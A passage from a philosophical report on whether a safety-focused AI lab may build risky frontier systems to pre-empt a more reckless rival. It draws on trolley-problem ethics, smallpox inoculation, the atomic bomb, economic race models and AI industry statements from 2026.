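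Neel argued that common-sense morality already makes exceptions to its rules, such as when someone consents to a risk or when an attacker leaves you little choice. He proposed another for cases where a terrible outcome may well happen anyway. You might then be permitted to add to the danger in one respect, provided you believe, after allowing for your own bias and overconfidence, that you are reducing it overall. This exception depends on there being a rival. He said he would consider a frontier developer highly reckless if it were the only one that could cause extinction, because it could then remove the danger by stopping.

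### Smallpox inoculation

Before vaccination, doctors exposed healthy people to a small new danger to protect them from a larger one. They inoculated people against smallpox by putting matter from a patient's sores into a cut in the skin. The person then caught smallpox, usually in a milder form, and was immune afterwards.

In Boston's smallpox epidemic of 1721, about 5,800 people caught the disease naturally and 844 of them died, about one in seven. The physician Zabdiel Boylston inoculated about 240 people, of whom six died, or one in forty. The comparison is rough because Boylston did not choose his patients at random and some of them may already have caught smallpox. It also overstates the benefit, since a healthy person who refused inoculation might have escaped the disease. Boston had about 11,000 inhabitants, so the average resident's chance of dying of smallpox that year was closer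 to 8 percent, still about three times the risk of dying from inoculation.

Inoculation created a new threat by any test philosophers apply to trolley cases, because a patient who died of it died from what the doctor had put into the wound. Yet it is hard to say that Boylston wronged the adults who asked him for it, including those who died, because they faced a large danger and chose a smaller one.

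But some people had no such choice. Boylston's first patients were his six-year-old son and two enslaved people in his household, one of them a small child. In London that summer, six condemned prisoners at Newgate agreed to be inoculated in return for a pardon, when the alternative was hanging. All six survived. Inoculated people could also give smallpox to their neighbours, who had not agreed to the risk, and fear of this helped turn Boston's authorities against Boylston.

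Governments sometimes imposed the risk of inoculation. In 1777 George Washington ordered the inoculation of the Continental Army without asking each soldier. His army was losing men to smallpox, and inoculating only the volunteers would have endangered everyone else in camp. Many people who care about consent would still defend the order, which suggests that a group facing a common danger does not always need every member's consent. But the order is easier to defend because Washington had authority over the soldiers and answered to Congress. A private doctor who secretly infected them because he judged the odds favourable would have had neither that authority nor that accountability.

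### Raising everyone's chances in advance

In one of her discussions of the trolley problem, Thomson appealed to what is in people's interest *ex ante*, meaning before anyone knows who will win and who will lose. Suppose six people will be on the tracks, none of them knows where, and each is equally likely to be in any of the six places. Each then has a five in six chance of dying if nobody turns the trolley and a one in six chance if a bystander does. All six therefore have reason to want the bystander to turn it.

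The philosopher Guido Pincione took up this idea in a 2007 article on the libertarian argument that the state may not harm some people in order to help others more. The permission to turn a trolley seems to undermine that argument. He thought the bystander may turn the trolley provided that doing so is in everyone's interest ex ante and the harm comes about in one of the ways that Kamm's Principle of Permissible Harm (PPH) allows.

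The careful lab seems to meet the first condition more easily than the bystander does. We can call turning the trolley good for everyone only if we imagine that people do not know which track they are on, since it is plainly bad for the one person on the side track. On our assumptions, everyone alive can know all the facts about their own situation and still prefer the lab's 5% risk to the rival's 20%, and nobody later turns out to have been sacrificed for the others.

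Kamm replied to Pincione that the first condition is a reason to save the greater number but is not enough to justify a killing. In Transplant, for example, six people who did not know which of them would be the healthy one would each have better odds if the surgeon operated, but this does not entitle the surgeon to take anyone's organs. So on Pincione's test the lab must also satisfy the PPH, and a lab whose own system causes the catastrophe generally does not.

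A defender can reply that the second condition does not apply here. Kamm designed it for conflicts in which some people will survive because others die, to determine when the survivors may gain at the victims' expense. There is no such conflict when the same people are at risk either way. The surgeon's victim can say, at the moment of the operation, that he has nothing to gain from it, whereas everyone still stands to gain when the lab builds its system. This reply seems right to me as far as it goes, but it makes the defence depend on the assumption that everyone faces the same two risks.

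Kamm also has a case in which both of Pincione's conditions seem to hold but turning the trolley towards someone is still wrong. A trolley is heading for eight people. A bystander can turn it towards one person or onto an empty road. Turning it onto the road would block his only route to five other people, whom he would otherwise save from a separate danger. If the fourteen did not know which position they were in, each would prefer him to turn it towards the one, since that gives each a one in fourteen chance of dying instead of five in fourteen. Kamm thinks he should block the road and let the five die. As with the tool that could save many lives, her reason is that he may not kill someone to protect a *means* of saving people.

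Some of what labs do looks like protecting a means of helping people later. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Holden Karnofsky about his decision to work at Anthropic, reports Karnofsky's view that some methods of reducing AI risk are available only to a company competing at the frontier. A lab that releases a risky model to stay at the frontier is protecting its ability to help later. Kamm's objection applies if the model endangers anyone the lab doesn't expect to help, but otherwise nobody is in the position of the one person in her case.

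### Secondary permissibility

Kamm's Principle of Secondary Permissibility may seem to defend the lab more directly. She thinks it is wrong to topple a man from a bridge to stop a trolley from killing five people, even if the fall would only paralyse his legs. But suppose a bystander is about to turn the trolley, permissibly, towards this same man, which would kill him. The bystander then becomes able to topple him instead, which would stop the trolley and paralyse his legs but leave him alive. Kamm thinks the bystander may now topple him, because this replaces a permissible act that would have been worse for him. It may even be the only permissible way to save the five.

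The lab could compare its system to the paralysis and its rival's to the death. But in Kamm's case, the bystander replaces something he himself would otherwise do and is permitted to do, whereas the lab replaces something another company would do and, by the lab's own account, ought not to do.

What the victim can demand depends on whether it would be permissible to kill him. The man on the bridge cannot insist on keeping both his life and his legs, because the bystander may turn the trolley on him. If a murderer were going to kill him instead, he could insist on both. If a bystander then proposed to paralyse him to save the five, he could reply that the murderer had no right to his life, and that the threat of murder gave no one else the right to paralyse him.

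The bystander may still injure the murderer's intended victim to save him, just as we may break someone's arm while pulling him out of the path of a car. This is an ordinary rescue, which doesn't need Kamm's principle. The lab's best hope is to show that it, too, acts on behalf of the people it endangers. Their wishes then matter much more, because a rescuer needs a special justification to ignore the wishes of the person being rescued.

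Kamm's principle can also count against the lab. If a safer system would displace the rival just as well, the lab may not build the more dangerous one, even if building it would otherwise be permissible. Something like this happened with inoculation. After Edward Jenner showed in the 1790s that the much milder cowpox protected people against smallpox, doctors had less and less excuse for inoculating people with smallpox itself, and in 1840 the British Parliament banned the practice.

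### Nobody has agreed to it

Burri argues that each of us should have primary say over what others may do to us because we can shape our lives according to our own ideas of the good. On this view, others may not do something to us merely because they have correctly worked out that it would be best for us. A competent patient may refuse an operation that would probably save her life, and the surgeon must accept her refusal even if it is foolish.

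In an emergency, doctors may operate on an unconscious patient without consent if they have no reason to think she would refuse. A defender could argue similarly that the public would accept a 5% risk in place of a 20% risk. Most people probably would, if those were the only options. But the public can be asked, and there is a third option that many people would choose, which is for nobody to build the system. A lab that asks people to choose between its system and its rival's leaves that option out. The prisoners at Newgate also preferred inoculation to hanging, but we can't infer from their agreement that they would have volunteered as free people.

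In the LessWrong thread, Ben thought it might be appropriate, or at least not plainly evil, for a developer to risk building such a system if it said loudly and publicly that it was building a potential doomsday machine, urged society to shut down its whole industry, and lobbied seriously for this. Another participant explained that this would be like asking for consent, since society would know what the developer was doing and could stop it. Neel found this position fairly reasonable, although he doubted that governments reliably express what an informed public wants.

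Neel's doubt is serious. The government may do nothing because the public accepts the risk, because it doesn't believe the warning, or because companies have lobbied against the law that would have stopped them. Inaction is good evidence of consent only if the developer hasn't contributed to that inaction. Samin accused Anthropic of lobbying against regulation and of not being fully frank with officials about the danger. He offered no documents for the second charge, and the company would dispute his account of its motives. But if he is right, Anthropic cannot treat the absence of a law as permission.

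### When only one system threatens some people

The same-people defence assumes that the two systems endanger everybody equally. That is plausible if the worry is extinction, but not if it is something else. Suppose the rival is an authoritarian government, and the main danger is that it will use AI to oppress its own citizens. People in other countries have less to fear from it. If the careful lab's system could escape control and kill people everywhere, the lab would be endangering those outsiders to protect the rival's citizens. This would resemble the V-1 deception, in which the people of South London faced more danger so that others would face less.

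People may also face the two dangers at different times. Suppose the careful lab would finish its system in five years and the rival in fifteen, with the same risks of 5% and 20%. Someone who is alive in five years but has only a 10% chance of living another ten would face a 5% risk from the lab's system, compared with a 2% risk from the rival's if the lab built nothing. The lab therefore increases the risk for her, and for anyone else alive then with less than a one in four chance of surviving until the rival finishes. The rival's system could kill children born after the fifth year, whereas a catastrophe from the lab's system would prevent them from being born.

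Similar questions arose about inoculation. In 1760 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli calculated that inoculating everyone would add about three years to the average life, even if one patient in 200 died of it. Jean le Rond d'Alembert, who also favoured inoculation, objected that averages could not settle whether an individual should accept it. Inoculation carries a risk of dying within weeks in return for a better chance of extra years that may come only in old age. D'Alembert thought a reasonable person might care more about the immediate danger. So might someone who would lose ten good years if the lab's system failed.

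This difficulty affects only part of the population, and a defender may reply that no large public decision benefits everyone. That is true, but the lab can no longer say that each person it endangers has better odds. It has to justify making some people worse off for the sake of others. The disputes about redirecting threats and creating new ones then return, at least for the people made worse off.

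### The lab gains from building

A surgeon who charges for an operation does nothing wrong, so making money doesn't by itself defeat the lab's defence. But profit makes the lab a worse judge of its own case. Suppose it believes that its rival's system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and its own has a 5% chance. If the first estimate is twice the true figure and the second is half, both risks are really 10%, and building its own system doesn't make anyone safer.

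Errors of this size would not be surprising, because nobody has measured these probabilities and everyone involved has reason to think well of their own company. Wiblin notes that Karnofsky's wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, which gives Karnofsky a large financial stake in its success. Wiblin thinks that because of this, people could not see Karnofsky as independent no matter where he worked. Karnofsky may still be right that many people can do the most good at such a company. But someone without a stake should check the lab's comparison, just as a patient whose surgeon owned the hospital and had invented the operation would be wise to get a second opinion.

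The gain also raises the question of whether the lab is acting on the public's behalf at all. A lab that wanted only to reduce the danger would stop if a more careful company took the lead or its rival gave up. If it would carry on, it has other reasons for building, and those reasons do not entitle it to impose a risk of death on people who have not agreed to it. In the case of Bob and the revolver, we would think differently of someone who had been hoping for an excuse to pull the trigger.

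### Objecting to better odds

Some people will object to the lab even if they accept its figures. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned and accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance at more than 10 percent within a decade. The writer Cal Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found this response more shocking than the resignation. Hubinger's figure was for AI in general, so Newport's title blames one company for a danger the whole industry shares. Still, his reaction is natural when someone says they may kill you, and it doesn't obviously become unreasonable because a competitor might be even more likely to do so.

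One LessWrong user objected that if someone is killing him and his friends because they think it better that they do it than somebody else, he will still ask them to stop. Another guessed that most people who understood the danger would think it wrong to risk extinction at all, and would largely ignore a company's claim to be reducing the risk at the margin. No survey supports this guess, but the objection doesn't depend on its popularity, since a person can have a complaint against the lab even if most people would not bother to make it.

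It is harder to say what the complaint requires of the lab. A surgeon can respect one patient's refusal and operate on the next, but nobody can opt out of an AI catastrophe. If the lab gave way to anyone who objected, everyone else would face the rival's 20% risk too, including people who would have preferred the lab's 5%. Each objector would in effect be choosing for the whole world, which is what they accuse the lab of doing.

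Kamm's view that the man on the side track may push the trolley back suggests a middle position. She points out that the ex ante argument cannot explain this view, because a rule that let people push trolleys back would lower everyone's chance of survival, judged in advance. But the man saves his own life by pushing the trolley back, whereas someone who sabotaged the careful lab would, on our assumptions, raise her own risk of death along with everyone else's. Her wish not to be killed by the lab's system may justify her in protesting, refusing to work there or campaigning for a law to close it, but not in exposing everyone else to the rival's system.

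## Whether the rival's threat is already on its way

A trolley that nobody touches will keep rolling towards the five, but a rival developer may never build its system. It may run out of money, fail to solve a technical problem, or agree to a ban. It may also work faster because the careful lab is catching up, which could make it more dangerous. The comparison of the rival's 20% risk with the lab's 5% left out both possibilities.

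### Why redirecting needs an independent threat

Thomson defended turning the trolley as a way to better distribute a harm that will occur whatever anyone does. If no harm would occur unless the bystander acted, there would be nothing to distribute, and the person on the side track could complain that nobody needed to die.

Uncertainty alone does not remove this justification. A trolley with bad brakes threatens the five even though it might stop in time, and a bystander may have good reason to turn it. The odds affect whether turning it is worthwhile, but the danger exists before the bystander acts.

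It matters more if the threat does not exist yet. In Thomson's example, Harry is a president who can deflect a Russian bomb to Worcester. If he had only a report that the Russians meant to build one, he would have nothing to deflect, and any bomb that fell on Worcester would be his own. Thomson did say that it makes no difference if the danger comes from a person, but the villain in her example had already started the trolley.

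The V-1 campaign lies somewhere in between, because many of the bombs had yet to be launched but the Germans were firing more every day. AI development is similar in that several companies keep releasing stronger models and will clearly try to build more. But the system that might kill everyone is not among the models they have released, and the claim that their work will lead to one is a prediction.

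The rival's threat may also depend on what the lab does. Imagine a trolley driver who has not decided whether to set off, but will if he sees someone start a second trolley. A bystander who starts the second trolley to stop him cannot claim to be responding to a danger that was already there. And since the driver can hear, the bystander ought to shout to him before doing anything that might kill someone. The equivalent for a lab would be to try persuasion, laws and treaties first.

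So the lab needs to know what the rival would do if the lab stayed out and tried these safer methods. It can't judge this from the danger the rival poses now, because competition from the lab may be adding to that danger.

### A simple model

Let *q* be the chance that the rival builds its system if the careful lab stays out, and *r* the chance that this system then causes a catastrophe. Without the lab, the risk is

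*q* × *r*

If the lab builds, its own system causes a catastrophe with probability *c*. If it does not, the lab displaces the rival with probability *s*. A rival that survives the competition builds with probability *q′*, and its system causes a catastrophe with probability *r′*. The total risk is

*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*) × *q′* × *r′*

Suppose that the rival has an 80% chance of building a system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the risk without the lab is 0.16. The lab's system has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and competition raises the rival's figures to 90% and 25%. If the lab has a 50% chance of displacing the rival, the total risk is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.157, which is barely lower than 0.16. If the chance of displacement is only 30%, the total is about 0.20, and building increases the risk by a quarter.

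The table uses invented figures to show how much depends on the rival's response. The lab's own risk stays at 5%, while what the rival does varies.

| How the rival responds | *q′* | *r′* | Total risk if *s* = 0.3 | Total risk if *s* = 0.5 | Displacement needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It carries on as before | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.156 | 0.126 | 28% |
| It races harder | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.200 | 0.157 | 49% |
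| It copies the lab's safeguards | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.130 | 0.107 | 4% |

The last row represents the "Race to the Top" that Amodei hopes for. If the lab's example brought the rival's risk of catastrophe below about 14.5%, building would reduce the total danger even if the lab never displaced anyone. So the case for the lab depends heavily on whether a new competitor makes a rival more or less careful, which is partly an empirical question.

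With these figures, the lab can only help if *q*, the rival's chance of building, is more than 25%, because even a lab that was certain to displace its rival would still expose people to its own 5% risk. The lab's restraint may also lower *q*. If *q* would be only 50% with the lab staying out, the risk without the lab falls to 10%, and the lab would need a 77% chance of displacing the rival to justify building.

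Competition may also raise the lab's own risk. If it doubled that risk to 10%, the total in the second row, with an even chance of displacement, would be about 0.20 instead of 0.157. The formula also assumes that the two systems fail independently and that there is only one rival, and it ignores timing.

### What race models find

Economists and philosophers have studied how competition changes these quantities, and much of this work goes back to *Racing to the precipice* (2016), in which Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled several teams racing to build advanced AI. In their model, precautions slow a team down, and the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. They found that adding teams can increase the danger, as can greater enmity between them, especially when taking risks matters more to winning than skill does. More surprisingly, the danger also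 rose when teams knew more about their own and one another's abilities.

The economist Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, assumed instead that every developer ends up with a product and that the products then compete. Looser restrictions make a product stronger, but past an unknown threshold, the product destroys everyone. A developer that is stricter than a competitor lowers its own chance of winning and protects nobody, because the looser product determines the risk. It therefore loosens its restrictions to match. In any stable outcome in the model, all the developers take the same precautions, and the one that most wants to win determines how strict these are.

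This would be bad for the careful lab, because it would stop being careful. But the result depends heavily on the single threshold, under which a strict developer adds no danger once a looser one exists. If each system could fail in its own way, as in the formula above, the lab's precautions would still protect people, and the lab would have less reason to abandon them.

Polborn also found that the risk is lowest with a lone developer, highest with two competitors, and falls again as more join, because a small relaxation of one developer's restrictions is then less likely to decide who wins. In his numerical example, each developer values winning at only a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe. If looser restrictions give a moderate advantage, his formula implies a risk of about 7% with two developers and 3% with ten. If a slight relaxation is nearly decisive, the risk is about 42%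 with two and 21% with ten. On this model, entering does the most harm when a lab's rival would otherwise be alone. A lab that joins several others may do little harm, though Armstrong and his colleagues would be less reassuring about the extra team.

The finance scholar Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considered two players who must each decide whether to deploy first. Suppose success is worth 100 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other, deploying costs 10, and the system has an even chance of being safe. A catastrophe costs each player 200, whoever causes it. On average, deploying first is worth 50 − 100 − 10 = −60, and letting the rival go first is worth −100. So each player would rather go first than let the rival do so, although both would be better off if nobody deployed.

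If the loss from a catastrophe doubles to 400, deploying first is worth −160 and waiting −200. The advantage of going first is still 40, because the loss appears on both sides and cancels out. In Tan's terms, the players are in a "suicide region", where it is rational to deploy first even though deployment has a negative expected value. With the original figures, a player who expects to be beaten to deployment will deploy for any prize worth more than 20, but the prize would have to exceed 220 for deployment to have a positive expected value.

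Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that does not strike first can expect to survive. Waiting is then a way to avoid the catastrophe, so the worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger the reason to wait.

The cancellation works only because Tan assumes that the other player will deploy if this one does not. He says he is modelling a race already under way, and contrasts it with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which the players decide before the race begins. In their model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from losing control of AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan's result therefore shows how people will behave if they all believe that the rival's system is coming anyway, but it cannot show that the system is coming.

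Tan's model also applies to players who think they are safer than their rivals. Suppose the player in the example believes its own system has a 60% chance of being safe, against 50% for the rival's. Even if the prize were worth nothing, deploying first would be worth −90 and waiting −100, so the player would deploy purely to keep the rival from doing so. Tan calls this extra incentive a "saviour premium", which grows with the cost of the catastrophe. The people most afraid of AI therefore have the strongest reason to race, as long as they believe their own systems are safer than their competitors'.

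He doubts that voluntary pauses will work, since they leave these payoffs unchanged. He would rather require developers to post a bond, which they would forfeit if they deployed without a safety certificate, and to share the gains with whoever comes second. Sharing the gains equally would remove the advantage of going first. Tan thinks that reliable monitoring would let a leader slow down while its rivals were far behind, but could provoke a sprint near the end. This agrees only partly with Armstrong and his colleagues, who found that information made things worse.

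### The argument that restraint changes the rival

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the assumption that the rival will race whatever happens. They mainly discuss competition between countries and argue from national self-interest, but they think the same points undermine the moral case for racing.

They start with a prisoner's dilemma between two countries and revise its payoffs. They lower the payoff when both race, because of the danger, and the payoff for racing alone, because a lead may be neither decisive nor lasting. A country that races alone then gets 3, the same as when neither races. If both race, each gets 1, and a country that holds back while the other races gets 0.

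Racing is no longer better in every case, but on these numbers it is still never worse if the opponent's choice is fixed. The argument for restraint therefore depends on influencing the opponent, as the authors stress. Suppose the opponent has a 90% chance of racing if this country races, but only a 40% chance if this country holds back. Racing is then worth 1.2 on average and holding back 1.8. Holding back is better whenever it makes the opponent less than two-thirds as likely to race. The authors warn against relying on anything but the order of their payoffs, so these figures only illustrate the reasoning.

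They give two reasons to think a country can influence whether its opponent races. A country that races persuades its opponent that racing is necessary, so the belief that a race is inevitable may bring one about. And a country that holds back can still use deterrence and offers of cooperation to keep its opponent from racing. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its opponent would race regardless, because they think nobody is in that position.

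They also explain why competition would make each system more dangerous. Testing a system for dangerous abilities does little good if competition keeps developers from stopping when a system fails the tests. If development moves twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Laws and institutions cannot adapt at the same speed.

This explanation of why *r′* exceeds *r* is more convincing than a claim that developers stop caring about safety. Even a conscientious company has less time to find problems in a race. The argument that restraint would lower *q* is weaker because it depends on predicting how particular governments would react. A defender of the careful lab could accept everything Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say about time and still doubt that the rival would slow down.

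### The atomic bomb as a test

The atomic bomb is a rare case in which we know what the feared rival was doing. The fear was reasonable at first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and Germany still had some excellent physicists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. The following March, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that a small amount of uranium-235 could make a bomb. They thought the only defence was the threat of retaliating with the same weapon, so work should begin at once in case the Germans had already started.

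Germany did have a programme, the Uranverein. But in 1942 the German authorities concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and the work shrank to modest research on a reactor that never sustained a chain reaction. The Allies did not know this until November 1944, when an intelligence mission led scientifically by the physicist Samuel Goudsmit found papers in Strasbourg showing how little the Germans had achieved. By then the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the bomb, had spent more than two years trying to beat a German programme that had largely given up on building one.

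Germany may even have been more cautious than the Allies supposed. Physicists on both sides worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Polborn quotes the memoir of Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, who reported that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. Speer's memoirs are self-serving, and time and expense probably mattered more to the decision. But if he is right, even a dictator in the middle of a war gave some thought to a danger that both sides shared, which one would not expect from Tan's model.

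On the American side, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, recalled first thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than risk ending humanity. According to an account that Polborn cites, Compton later decided to proceed if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower. Polborn considers such precision a fantasy, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had the right model. He points out that the designers of an early American hydrogen bomb misjudged one of its ingredients, and the explosion was about two and a half times as powerful as they had predicted.

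Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project from Liverpool in early 1944. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he wrote that he had persuaded himself that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. Late in 1944 James Chadwick, who led the British scientists there, told him that the Germans seemed to have given up on building a bomb. Rotblat asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

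Almost everyone else stayed. Rotblat wrote that colleagues most often gave scientific curiosity as their reason. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers if they left. He also recalled hearing General Leslie Groves, the project's director, say months earlier that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union.

The scientists had to act on what they knew in 1940, when nobody could rule out a German bomb, so this history does not show that they were wrong to begin. It does show how long a mistaken estimate of *q* can last when the rival works in secret, and how little correcting it may change once a project has acquired other purposes, as this one had.

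The Manhattan Project also affected a country it was not racing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb, after noticing that Western journals had stopped publishing research on fission. In 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, which it had copied closely from an American design with the help of spies. Stalin might well have wanted the bomb in any case, but the American project gave him a reason to hurry and much of the design. In the terms of the model, the project raised *q′* for the Soviet Union but did not displace a German bomb, because none was coming.

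The comparison with AI is imperfect because Rotblat wanted a weapon that would deter a German one, while the careful lab hopes that its system will keep the rival's from being built or used. AI companies also know much more about one another than the Americans and Germans did, since they sell their products publicly. It should therefore be easier for them to notice that a rival has stopped, though it may not be easier for them to stop in response.

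### How each developer can be another's trolley

The rival can also argue that it must preempt a reckless developer. Suppose two labs each think the other is the dangerous one. Each points to the other's progress as proof that the threat is already on its way, and each may be right that the other will not stop, because both reason the same way. If the two labs stopped together, neither would face the threat that justified its work.

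Two rival developers cannot both be right that they are the safer one, though each may sincerely believe it. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as people who justify going faster by their confidence in their own approach to safety. When several developers believe they are the safest, each receives a saviour premium and they all hurry, though at most one of them has the safest system.

The same thing can happen between countries. Amodei worries about authoritarian governments, but an official in Beijing could find equally good reasons to worry about the United States. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise to stay ahead of China. They also note that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

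Yet they concluded in October 2026 that China did not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. Two of them, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had made a similar point in 2025, citing research that found no sign of such a race in China's public rhetoric or visible investment. Public evidence can miss a secret programme, but anyone who justifies building by pointing to a Chinese race ought to have evidence of one, not just fear, particularly as American statements about winning could help to start it.

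This symmetry does not make every such argument false, since one developer may really be more careful and its rival may intend to go ahead. But an honest but mistaken developer would give the same reasons as one who was right, so people cannot tell them apart by what they say. The public would have to look at how each behaves when a rival offers to slow down.

### What rivals said and did in 2026

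Amodei made something like such an offer in September 2026. In his first essay on pacing the frontier, he proposed that AI companies slow down when safety measures cannot keep up. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies, firms in democratic countries would coordinate their standards, and governments would eventually reach global agreements. According to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, he thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially if developers used the time well. He had seen little sense in slowing down when others suggested it in 2023, but now thought the situation "totally different".

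Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to pace the frontier, and he promised to give outside evaluators similar access to OpenAI. Musk wrote that Amodei was right and repeated his proposal that competitors review one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay a step on the "right path forward" and linked it to his plan for a standards body, which would test frontier models and could eventually coordinate a slowdown.

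Unlike trolleys, these people respond to evidence and to each other. Amodei changed his mind when the evidence changed, and within a day his announcement had led his main rival to adopt one of his proposals. A defender of the careful lab can take this as a sign that a company at the frontier influences the others, as the "Race to the Top" requires. But it also weakens the claim that the rivals will go ahead whatever happens, because if OpenAI follows Anthropic on evaluators, it might also stop if Anthropic did.

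But agreeing to evaluators is easier than giving up a lead. International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* also pointed out that Musk, who supported the call, has a company that sells Anthropic a lot of data-centre capacity. In September the executives said that they would welcome a slowdown if others joined, but nobody offered to stop alone. We can infer little from that about what any of them would do if only one company stopped.

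Others have given less encouraging signals. In August Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Trump rejected calls for a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. The same article compares two precedents. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to limit their work on recombinant DNA until they understood it better. Boeing, under pressure to catch up with Airbus, hid the limitations of its 737 Max, and people died as a result. The article concludes that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do.

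Anthropic's pause in November went further, and Amodei also proposed principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among these principles risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI wants to pace the frontier too, although the company's November statement combined that wish with a commitment to keep building.

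A pause by one company is a better test than a statement of support, because the others then have to choose. Their response will take longer to see and will be hard to interpret. A rival that carries on during a six-week delay might still stop if the leading company stopped for good and published its reasons.

Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, has described the same uncertainty. Speaking for himself, he said that if he ran an AI company and could not tell whether its system was dangerous, his big question would be what a pause could achieve. Announcing one might alarm the world into regulating AI, or competitors might laugh at the company and continue. He thought this was a difficult political judgement and could not say in advance at what level of capability he would stop.

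The essay that accompanied Anthropic's pause also bears on *r*. In it, Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully people train their models, whether they can look inside them, and whether they are willing or required to hold them back. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that all will be well if everyone does their job. But if Amodei is right that careful choices can lower the risk, then the risk from a rival is no more fixed than the risk from his own company. Laws and shared research might reduce the rival's risk without anyone displacing the rival.

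### Carlsmith on actors who will not coordinate

Carlsmith thinks that only an appeal to what others will do could justify building superintelligence, and he has considered whether this appeal is self-defeating. If the race is a prisoner's dilemma, one might say that a developer should act on the policy it wants everyone to adopt, and so should stop. This reasoning has support from some decision theories, under which an agent should take into account that others who think similarly will probably make the same choice.

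He replies that some current and potential competitors do not think in a similar way. Their stated beliefs and intentions suggest that they would keep going even if everyone else agreed to stop, so one developer's decision to stop would not be a sign that they would stop too. He considers the suggestion that a developer should follow the policy these people would adopt if they were wiser, but finds it less natural.

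Arithmetic gives him some support. If four rivals each had an 80% chance of stopping when the careful lab did, and they decided independently, the chance that all four would stop would be only 41%. Since it takes just one to build the system, the lab could be right about premise 1 even if most of its competitors were quite reasonable.

But rivals do not have to think alike to obey the same law. Carlsmith supports coordinated and enforced limits on superintelligence until people understand much better how to build it safely, and a government can enforce such limits against a company that would never volunteer. His reply therefore answers the demand that a lab stop by itself better than the demand that it work for a general halt. He also accepts that Anthropic should perhaps leave the race unilaterally at some point, and wishes he were more confident that it would do so despite its commercial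 momentum.

Developers who would go ahead regardless also create a problem for premise 3. The lab needs a rival that would continue if the lab held back but stop if the lab succeeded. Some companies may be like this, since one that ignored every appeal to caution might still close if its investors left for a better product. A government that wanted superintelligence for its own security probably would not stop, because seeing another country succeed could make it more determined.

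Suppose that such a government is certain to build a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that the careful lab has only a 10% chance of displacing it. If the lab builds, the total risk rises from 20% to about 22%. The rival's threat is as independent of the lab as the trolley is of the bystander, but the lab still makes things worse because its own system adds more risk than its small chance of displacing the rival removes.

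## Whether the lab is a bystander or already a cause of the danger

So far, this report has treated the careful lab as Thomson's bystander, who did not set the trolley in motion. But some labs have contributed to the danger, because their founders did research that rivals now use or their products led rivals to hurry. Foot's original example had a driver instead of a bystander, and Thomson eventually decided that only the driver may turn the trolley.

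### Thomson's change of mind

In *Turning the Trolley* (2008), Thomson gave up her view of more than twenty years that a bystander may turn a trolley away from five people and onto one. She imagined a bystander with three choices: he can do nothing and let five workmen die, turn the trolley to the right and kill one workman, or turn it to the left and kill himself. Thomson thought that he may not sacrifice the workman when he could sacrifice himself, but that morality does not require him to give up his life. A bystander who does not want to die must therefore let the five die.

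Thomson then returned to the ordinary case, in which the bystander cannot turn the trolley on himself. Most people would not do so even if they could, and she thought they could not decently sacrifice the workman when they would refuse to sacrifice themselves. She thought that even the few who would sacrifice themselves may not turn the trolley on the workman, because he has not agreed to die and has no duty to agree.

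The trolley driver differs from a bystander because he will kill the five if he does not turn. Kamm quotes Thomson's comparison with a motorist whose brakes fail as he approaches five people. If the motorist takes his hands off the wheel, he runs them down and can't claim that he merely let them die. Killing them would be unjust, so he must steer towards one person instead, even if that person objects. If he can steer so that only he himself dies, he must do that.

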